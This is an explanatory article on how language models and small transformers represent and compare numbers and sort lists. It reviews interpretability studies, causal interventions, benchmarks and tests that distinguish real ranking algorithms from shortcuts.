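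Activations encode more about a number than its magnitude. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that different model families represent numbers with wave-like patterns so similar that they are broadly interchangeable. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models encode a number's last digit (the number modulo 10). A pattern that repeats every ten numbers can help with arithmetic, but it can't rank 7 and 17 because it is the same for both.

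### Numbers split into several tokens

In the small sorting models, each number was one token, but many language models split numbers into several tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use one token per digit, while Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly uses one token per group of three digits.

A whole number's size depends on how many digits it has as well as what they are, so 1023 is larger than 987 even though its first digit is smaller. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, the model can't determine a number's size until it reaches the last digit. After a decimal point, more digits don't make a number larger, so 0.123 is smaller than 0.9.

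A model that reads numbers digit by digit also has to write its answer that way, starting with the leading digit of the larger number and continuing with the remaining digits of the same number. An experiment that checks only the first digit can therefore miss mistakes in the rest.

### A number line learned from neighbours

Text can't contain a comparison of every pair of numbers, so a language model has to infer some of the order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) tested whether a small transformer can infer a whole order from comparisons between neighbours. Each item was a single token with no numerical value. Singh trained the model only on pairs of items next to each other in a hidden order, then tested it on all other pairs. With 15 items, this gives 28 training questions and 182 test questions, counting each pair in both directions.

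Psychologists call this task transitive inference. People and animals do better on distant pairs than on close ones. This is expected if they place the items along a mental number line, but hard to explain if they reason step by step from neighbour to neighbour.

Singh's one-layer model, with about 50,000 parameters, developed something similar. As it began to answer the distant pairs correctly, its token embeddings moved close to a line. With 15 items, position along this line had a correlation of 0.96 with true rank. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, also rose with the distance between the items. This effect remained even when all the answers were right.

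Singh explains the line with an idealised model in which each item i has a score s_i along one direction, and the item with the higher score counts as larger. Training requires neighbouring scores to differ by at least γ, and weight decay favours short embeddings. Any part of an embedding that points away from the scoring direction adds length without helping, so the best solution lies on a line. Gaps wider than γ also add length, so the spacing is equal:

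$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

For five items, the scores are −2γ, −γ, 0, γ and 2γ. Neighbouring items differ by γ, and the first and last differ by 4γ. The model therefore ranks distant pairs correctly without training on them, and with a larger margin than for neighbours.

In the trained model, the items at the ends lay further out than equal spacing predicts. Singh attributes this to their having only one neighbour, but the end items also have only one neighbour in the idealised model, which still gives equal spacing. A better explanation is that the real training loss keeps falling as gaps widen beyond γ. Widening a gap in the middle pushes many items outwards, while widening the last gap moves only one, so weight decay compresses the middle most.

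The line formed only with weight decay, and both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated later in training. Singh reports results from the point in training where accuracy on the test pairs was highest.

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model. Along one of the main axes of variation, the digits from 0 to 9 had a correlation of about 0.81 with their order, and the months had 0.41. The result for months is weak evidence, because twelve randomly placed points would have a correlation of about 0.4 on average along the best of three axes. Singh suggests that the months fit a line badly because the calendar is a cycle. The directions that best predicted rank for digits, months and size words were nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that this model has no general direction for rank.

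Singh describes all these results as correlational and did not test in either the small model or the language model whether moving an item along the line changes the answer.

### Why decoding a rank doesn't show that the model uses it

A probe can succeed by doing the comparison itself. If the activations contain log a along one direction and log b along another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and read the answer from the sign, even if no later layer does so. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that at one point in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a straight line separates the prompts in which the first number is larger from the others, although the neurons that compare the numbers come later.

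Information can also appear too late in a model to be useful. Yuchi and colleagues found that the best probes for scientific notation were near the last layer. Across their models, the accuracy of probes in the first three layers was a good predictor of how often the models answered correctly, even though these probes were much less accurate than the later ones. They speculate that later layers have more opportunity to use information that is available early.

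Some controls make it less likely that a probe's success is an accident. Hindupur and colleagues also trained probes to predict a number at positions before it appears in the prompt. Activations there can't depend on the number, so the scores show how well a probe does without any information about it. Testing on new examples also matters. When they used 16 examples to find a direction that controlled the model's answer, it worked on all 16 but on only 68.8% of new ones, so they used 128 instead.

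These controls help show that the information is present. To test whether better representations improve answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's error to the loss during fine-tuning. Mean accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. This suggests a causal link, but the extra loss also gave the models more feedback on the same comparison. A more direct test is to change the activations while the model is answering.

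### How one language model finds the larger of two numbers

In an early study of this kind, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien described a comparison circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They suspected that the model's structured representations of numbers contributed to the comparison, but could not show a causal effect.

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, one worked example followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

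The researchers' main method is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one prompt into another. For example, the model reads (12, 61), where the correct answer is the larger number, 61, and the researchers insert activations from (99, 61). The model then answers 12. It would answer 99 if the inserted activations carried the larger value itself, so they carry the information that the first number is larger. The model computes the position of the larger number (an argmax) and then copies the number in that position.

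The comparison takes place in four steps:

- By layer 13, the size of each number is available along a single direction at its last digit. The numbers as a whole lie on a curve, but the model mostly uses this one straight direction.
- In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, along a new direction. The two sizes now lie along nearly perpendicular directions in a shared plane.
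- Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 make comparisons within limited ranges of the two numbers, or detect that the numbers are in a certain range.
- Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal along one direction that indicates which number is larger.

Replacing these small parts of the activations was often enough to change the answer. The table shows how often the model wrote the number the intervention should produce, depending on which of the two numbers differed between the prompts.

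| Part replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| First number's direction, layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
| Second number's direction, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| Plane with both sizes, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Comparison direction, layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

The 0% result is a useful check because the second number's direction should have no effect when only the first number differs. Hindupur and colleagues fitted the layer-15 direction to cases where the first number differed, which may explain why it worked less well in the other column.

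Replacing more of the activations sometimes worked less well. When the researchers replaced all the activations after layer 14 at the second number's last digit, the first digit of the answer was as intended in 98.5% of cases, but the whole number was as intended in only 11.5%. In a similar intervention one layer earlier, they inserted activations from (71, 89) into (71, 52), and the model wrote 59, combining the 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89.

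This mechanism differs from the one in Gross and colleagues' models, where attention ranks the numbers by giving larger ones higher scores. In Qwen, the head in layer 14 attends to the first number whatever its value, and the MLPs compare the numbers. Twelve of the nearly 38,000 neurons in the two MLPs play a large part, since holding them at their original values greatly reduced the effect of replacing the plane.

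The evidence has two main gaps. First, every pair of numbers in the interventions had different leading digits and differed by at least 10, so the experiments don't show how the model compares 41 with 40, which it also gets right. Second, the experiments mostly show that changing certain components is enough to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that these components are necessary, because the model may be able to reach the same answer without them.

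### From pairs to lists

Given three numbers, the same model seems to track whether each is the largest so far. For (7, 3, 9), this gives yes, no and yes, and the last "yes" marks the maximum. Layer 15 contains this signal at the second and third numbers, and in layer 20 a head at the end of the prompt attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may locate the last "yes", but they leave the details to future work. The causal evidence is also weaker than for pairs. Replacing components changed the answer too rarely to be a useful measure, so they measured how far the logits moved instead.

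Signals of this kind don't give a model enough information to find the second largest number. The lists (5, 9, 7) and (5, 9, 3) both give yes, yes, no, but the second largest number is at position 3 in the first list and position 1 in the second.

No published study appears to isolate a complete circuit in a large language model for finding the k-th largest number, the median or the top-k. Benchmarks include such tasks, though. *BeyondBench* (2025) has one for the second maximum, which it defines as the largest value below the maximum, so copies of the maximum don't count separately.

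There is better evidence on how language models select list items by category. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues studied Llama-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025). When a prompt asks for the fruit in a list, certain attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to the fruit. The researchers copied the query vectors of these heads into a prompt that asked for a different category in a different list. In 86.3% of cases, the fruit in the new list became the most probable item. The query vectors therefore carry the selection criterion separately from the list.

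Sen Sharma and colleagues also ablated 79 of these filter heads, which make up less than 2% of the model's heads. Accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 99.6%. This is evidence that the model needs the filter heads for this task. However, it could still count matching items fairly well without the heads identified for counting.

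Finding the fruit in a list is easier than finding the second largest number, because whether an item is a fruit doesn't depend on the other items. A filter head could select the second largest number only if earlier layers had already marked each number's rank. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test numerical ranks. The heads almost never worked for finding rhymes, which, like ranks, depend on something other than meaning.

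The order of the prompt also matters. When the question came before the list, Llama-70B mostly marked the matching items as it read them and retrieved the marked item at the end. Hindupur and colleagues' prompts also mention the maximum before giving the numbers, and their model also marked numbers as it read them. A prompt that gives the numbers first might lead to a different procedure. Even with the question first, the causal mask hides later numbers, so a model can mark a number as the largest so far but not as the largest overall, unless that number is the last in the list.

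### Comparisons that fail near a tie

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models to compare quantities with units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close, which fits the approximation view.

A correct procedure for comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m can compare the numbers and the units separately and add the results. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 110 exceeds 1.2 by about 1.96, but a centimetre is 2 below a metre. The sum is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 110 cm is slightly shorter. If a model used only the direction of each difference, it would have no good basis for choosing, because the numbers would suggest that 110 cm is longer and the units would suggest that 1.2 m is.

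For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, features that recorded only these directions explained 82% of the variation in the model's preference between the two answers, while the exact difference explained 69%. When the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the directions explained 76% and the exact difference explained 2%. The overall pattern was the same for other models and units. It held for both model families even though they split numbers differently, so digit-by-digit reading is unlikely to be the main cause.

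Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the activations fitted to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. This changed the model's answers as predicted more often than replacing parts fitted to the two complete quantities. But they made these predictions by adding the exact differences, which is a correct rule. The interventions therefore support the claim that the model treats numbers and units separately, while the evidence that it uses only rough cues comes mainly from the statistical fit.

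### Accuracy on lists

The most detailed results by list length are in *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025). Herbold asked seven models to sort lists of 2 to 256 items and return only the sorted list. On the basic tasks, which used integers, decimals and English words, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in hidden text before answering, scored 0.984 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, scored 0.931. The two models differed by a statistically significant amount only on lists of 256 items. DeepSeek-r1-70b also reasons before answering but scored 0.562, so written reasoning did not guarantee a better result.

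These scores combine the order of the output, its format, and whether it contains the right items, so they are not the share of lists that a model sorted perfectly. A perfectly ordered list of 256 with one item missing would score 0.999. Order was the smaller problem on the basic tasks, where GPT-4o scored 0.986 for order alone. On long lists, all the models dropped items or added new ones.

These models are several generations old. Later in 2025, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reported that almost all the models it tested had perfect accuracy on sorting and on finding the minimum and maximum, and called such tasks effectively solved. There seem to be no published accuracies by list length for the leading models of 2026.

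*Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on lists of 100 and 1,000 items. The models often failed when asked directly for the maximum, especially on the longer lists. The only reliable method for 1,000 items was a tournament, in which an ordinary program ran the rounds and the language model compared two items at a time.

A tournament among 1,000 items is less sensitive to errors than a single pass through the list, although both need 999 comparisons. The largest item has to win about ten comparisons in a tournament, but about 500 on average in a single pass. If each comparison were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a tournament would find the largest item about 99% of the time, compared with about 63% for a single pass.

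A model can also make a task easier by writing down intermediate results. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives an example in which Microsoft's Phi-4 found the median of seven numbers by first writing them in order as 34, 116, 209, 385, 508, 516 and 827. It then only had to copy the fourth number, 385. To write the list, it could repeatedly find the next larger number, as the small sorting models do. If a model instead writes and runs code, ordinary software does the ranking. Correct answers from either method don't show that the model can find a median in its activations alone.

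## Tests that separate a ranking algorithm from a shortcut

A high score doesn't show how a model found the answer, even when it answers in one step without writing out a sorted list. For example, a hypothetical shortcut for finding the second largest of ten different numbers in random order is to split the positions into fixed groups, take the largest number in each, and return the second largest of these maxima.

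Suppose the groups are five pairs of positions. If the two largest numbers are in different pairs, each is the maximum of its pair, and the shortcut is right. If they share a pair, the shortcut discards the second largest and returns the third largest. Only one of the other nine positions is in the largest number's pair, so the shortcut is right 8/9 of the time, or 89%. With two groups of five, four of the other nine positions are in the largest number's group, and accuracy falls to 5/9, or 56%.

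The problem is even harder to see with some measures of accuracy, such as average error. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the second and third largest are 1/11 apart on average. The pair shortcut returns the third largest instead of the second one time in nine, so its average error is 1/99, or about 1% of the range. A researcher who saw only that figure could easily mistake the shortcut for a slightly noisy ranking algorithm.

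A transformer with position embeddings could run the shortcut with five heads, each attending to the larger number in one pair, and an MLP that picks the second largest of five numbers. No published study seems to have found a trained model that does this. But the shortcut's accuracy is not far from that of real networks such as ARC's 432-parameter network, which is right on 95.3% of lists of the same length.

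### Tests on the answers

If a model makes no errors on 10,000 random lists, its error rate on random lists is probably below 0.03%. But it could still fail on every list of a kind that random sampling almost never produces. Behavioural tests therefore use lists built to expose a particular weakness. The last column shows how the pair shortcut performs on them.

| Test | What a pass counts against | Result for the pair shortcut |
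|---|---|---|
| Reorder the same list | Dependence on position | Wrong in 1 of 9 orders |
| Change the values but keep their order | Dependence on the size of gaps | No effect |
| Repeat the largest value | Removing every copy of a value at once | Wrong when both copies share a pair |
| Use consecutive values | Margins that are too small for close numbers | Still 89% |
| Use only very small or very large values | Adjustments that fit only common numbers | Still 89% |
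| Use lists of 20 | Rules tied to the training length | 21% or 95% |
| Ask for every k | A trick that works for one rank | 100%, 89%, 67%, 38%, 13%, then 0% |

The value tests don't expose the pair shortcut, because it only compares numbers and ignores the size of the gaps between them. These tests can only use numbers in the model's vocabulary, but they can still change the gaps a lot without changing any rank, for example by replacing (7, 3, 9, 5) with (70, 3, 71, 69). Consecutive values make the single-stage sorting models fail but don't change the pair shortcut's accuracy.

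Shuffling a list quickly reveals the shortcut, which has only about a 0.3% chance of answering correctly on all 50 of 50 random shuffles. A more systematic test places the two largest numbers at each of the 45 possible pairs of positions. The shortcut is always right for 40 of these pairs and always wrong for the other five, which are the pairs it groups together.

The tie test needs a rule for whether copies of a value count separately or as one. The pair shortcut doesn't follow either rule consistently, because it returns the repeated value in most orders but the next value down when both copies are in the same pair.

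The shortcut's accuracy on longer lists depends on how it handles the added positions. If it uses only the first 10 positions, its accuracy on lists of 20 is 21%, because the two largest numbers must both be in the first half and in different pairs. If it also pairs the added positions, it fails only when the two largest numbers share a pair, which has a 1 in 19 chance, so accuracy rises to 95%. A model can therefore do better on longer lists than on its training lists and still use a shortcut.

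Asking for every k is the most demanding test here. The k-th largest of the pair maxima is the right answer only if no two of the k largest numbers share a pair, which becomes less likely as k grows. From k = 6 onward, there aren't enough maxima. The test requires a model that takes k as an input or writes out the whole sorted list.

A model could pass every test at its training length without using the algorithm a researcher has in mind. Suppose a network runs the pair shortcut twice, using pairings with no pair in common, and returns the larger result. Each run returns either the second or the third largest number. The two largest can share a pair in only one run, so at least one run returns the second largest. This procedure is correct on every list of ten, although it never counts how many elements are larger than a given one.

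Trained networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. Gatmiry and colleagues cite earlier work on modular addition, in which networks learned one of two mechanisms, called Clock and Pizza, and architecture settings could determine which one they learned. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell such mechanisms apart.

### Swapping a variable between two lists

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network finds the second largest number by comparing and counting. Each position should then hold the number of larger elements somewhere in its activations, and a later step should copy the number whose count is 1. An interchange intervention can test this with two lists:

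| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Larger elements in A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| List B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Larger elements in B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |

The researcher runs the network on A but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the counts with those from B. The count of 1 is now at position 4, where A has a 5. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the network will answer 5, which is wrong for both lists. If the activations hold something else, the prediction changes:

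| What the replaced activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The count of larger elements at each position | 5 |
| The answer itself | 6 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 7 |
| The maximum of positions 1 and 2 | 8 |

In the last row, the pair shortcut's two maxima for A are 7 and 9. Replacing the 7 with the 8 from B makes the second largest 8, which isn't in A. Counting and the pair shortcut both give the right answers for A and B, so their answers on these two lists can't distinguish them.

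One successful swap doesn't rule out other explanations. The network would also answer 5 if the activations held only the answer's position in B, which is 4. To distinguish between counts and the answer's position in a network that takes k as an input, the researcher could ask for the third largest number in A and insert activations saved while the network was finding the second largest in B. If the activations hold counts, the network should select position 3, where B has a count of 2, and answer 9. If they hold the answer's position, it should still answer 5.

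Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such tests. It compares a network N with a program P by matching each variable Z of the program to a location L in the network's activations. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every pair of lists b and s,

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = P_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$$

The left side is the network's answer to b when the activations at L come from s, and the right side is the program's answer to b when Z has the value it would have for s. The equation has to hold for every variable in the program, and for swaps of several variables at once. In practice, researchers try a sample of pairs and report how often the two sides agree.

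High agreement can be misleading if the location is too large or the researcher tries too many locations. Replacing all of the network's activations with B's gives B's answer whatever algorithm the network uses. If the researcher tries enough locations, one of them may fit the sampled pairs by chance, so the test needs new lists. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient. They cite Méloux and colleagues' result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

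One method compares two models without describing either model's algorithm. It makes a variant of each model by altering components that don't affect the model's behaviour. It then checks whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, after allowing for linear transformations. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

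Sun and Toneva tried this on a task related to ranking, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The sorting programs averaged a score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting programs, so comparing activations distinguished the two groups, which accuracy did not. Trained models may have less orderly activations than these transformers, which were made from written programs. On a language task, however, the score also separated two families of pretrained models that earlier studies had found to use different circuits, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

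### Recovering a program from the weights

A swap requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, whereas decompiling tries to derive the algorithm from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to read a transformer's weights and write the corresponding RASP program. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. But all the weights came from the Tracr compiler, which produces much tidier weights than training does.

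*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, starts from ordinary trained transformers. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. Most variables have one entry per vocabulary token or one per position, so a person can read them. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

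The method then removes as many lines as it can by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection and training the gates to close while keeping the output close to the original. A closed connection passes on a constant instead of information about the input. Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables of weights with simple library operations, such as "key equals query", where it can. The program must still match the model on at least 90% of inputs to count as a success.

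Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, some models still worked on the longer inputs, and the method recovered programs from those models. It failed on models for the other three tasks, which were binary addition, deciding whether the number of ones is even, and copying strings with repeats. Models generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), and the method succeeded on nine of those 14.

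Decompilation failed on five models that generalize, so a failed decompilation is weak evidence against an algorithm. The method has to replace layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector according to its spread, with a fixed scaling, and this changed the output of those five models too much. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail even when a model runs a short program.

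A readable program can be wrong on longer inputs. When ten models per task were trained from different seeds, the method recovered programs from at least three models that were less than 90% accurate on the longest inputs. Another test used six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor at lengths over 100. When the program had to match the model only up to length 50, decompilation worked for three of them. For the other three, the method still found no short program, even at lengths where their answers were almost always right. This fits the approximation view, though it could also reflect the limits of the method.

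Sorting gave some of the most consistent results. All ten seeds of a one-layer, one-head model generalized and could be decompiled. Pruning left the same connections in every model, the final programs took only two forms, and the matching weight tables had an average correlation of 0.96. This consistency supports the algorithmic view and contrasts with Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer models, which split into two types. Training has fewer ways to arrive at different structures when a model has only one layer and one head.

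The recovered program for one of these sorters has five lines and follows the next-larger rule. It matched the model on 95% of lists after pruning and on 90% after the remaining simplifications. One wrong number makes a whole list count as a mismatch, so for a typical list of 75 numbers, 90% corresponds to agreement on about 99.9% of individual numbers if errors are independent. But the program still misses something the model does on one list in ten, and its MLP step remained a learned function, which Huang and colleagues interpreted from sample inputs and outputs.

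The sorting model was 97.8% accurate on lists of up to 50 numbers and 100% accurate on longer ones. This is less surprising given that the vocabulary had only 150 numbers. A list of length 150 contains all of them, so the answer is always the same run of consecutive integers, and a model could get it right by adding 1 at each step. At length 125, the next number in the sorted list is 1 larger about 83% of the time. Lists this long test whether the model can separate close numbers, but they hardly test wide gaps, where other sorting models make their mistakes.

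A model's program can also change after its accuracy has stopped improving. In a string-copying task, Huang and colleagues recovered a program from one checkpoint, and it matched two preceding tokens separately and added the results. With further training, the model moved to a more complex program that combined three tokens in the MLP, while its performance stayed about the same.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

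*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a conclusion closer to the approximation view for ordinary arithmetic in language models. The study used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as one token. A few attention heads move information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the model's performance.

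Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they can give 158 the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern they had defined.

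Researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy dropped by 29% on average, from about 95%, on prompts that matched the pattern, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. For a given prompt, switching off neurons of several matching types lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that didn't match.

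The heuristics also helped to explain the model's errors. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might fail where too few heuristics applied. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, the heuristics developed gradually and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint they studied. They found no sign that the model first learned an algorithm and later replaced it with heuristics.

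Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that these findings depend partly on how people chose to classify the neurons. They also note that models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently, because methods such as written addition work on separate digits.

Neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern can also combine into an exact rule. If one set of neurons restricts the result to between 150 and 159, and another restricts its last digit to 8, only 158 is possible. Each pattern is crude on its own, as is each run of the pair shortcut. The combined rule is exact only if the patterns cover every case and combine correctly, which they did not always do in Llama3-8B.

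Later work on number comparison has found evidence of both algorithms and shortcuts. The limited-range neurons that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen look like heuristics, but together they produce a variable that an algorithm would use. The models that Sasaki and colleagues studied seem to rely more on rough cues.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic could argue that "algorithm" and "heuristic" are two ends of a scale. The group shortcut seems to support this. With groups of g positions, its accuracy on ten numbers is

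$$1 - \frac{g-1}{9}$$

which is 56% for groups of five, 89% for pairs and 100% for groups of one. In the last case the shortcut has become the correct procedure, and nothing in its description has changed except the group size. Trained models are on such a scale too, since softmax only approximates selection and even the two-stage sorters fail when a gap is wide enough. Compact proofs and surprise accounting likewise measure how far an explanation goes instead of giving a yes or no.

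Two procedures with the same accuracy can still work differently, even though there is no natural accuracy at which a heuristic becomes an algorithm. Suppose that a counting network has enough internal noise to be wrong on one list in nine, like the pair shortcut. Its errors will be concentrated on lists where the second and third largest numbers are close, regardless of their positions. The pair shortcut makes its errors at five particular pairs of positions, however far apart the numbers are. A researcher could also tell the two apart by swapping counts, which changes the counting network's answer predictably but is impossible in the pair shortcut because it has no counts.

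This reply is less convincing when a model mixes procedures, as Qi and Zhong's third sorter seems to, because no single set of variables would then predict the result of every swap. A researcher can still report how often each program predicts the result, separately for close numbers, wide gaps and repeats, which is more informative than labeling the model a ranking algorithm or a shortcut.

Whether a method counts as an algorithm or a shortcut also depends on which inputs the claim covers. The shortcut with two pairings is exact on lists of ten, so it counts as an algorithm if the model accepts only that length. It is undefined on lists of eleven until we specify how to pair the extra position. The five-line sorting program describes its model well on lists drawn from 150 numbers, but those tests don't show whether the next-larger rule would hold across the wider gaps of a larger vocabulary.
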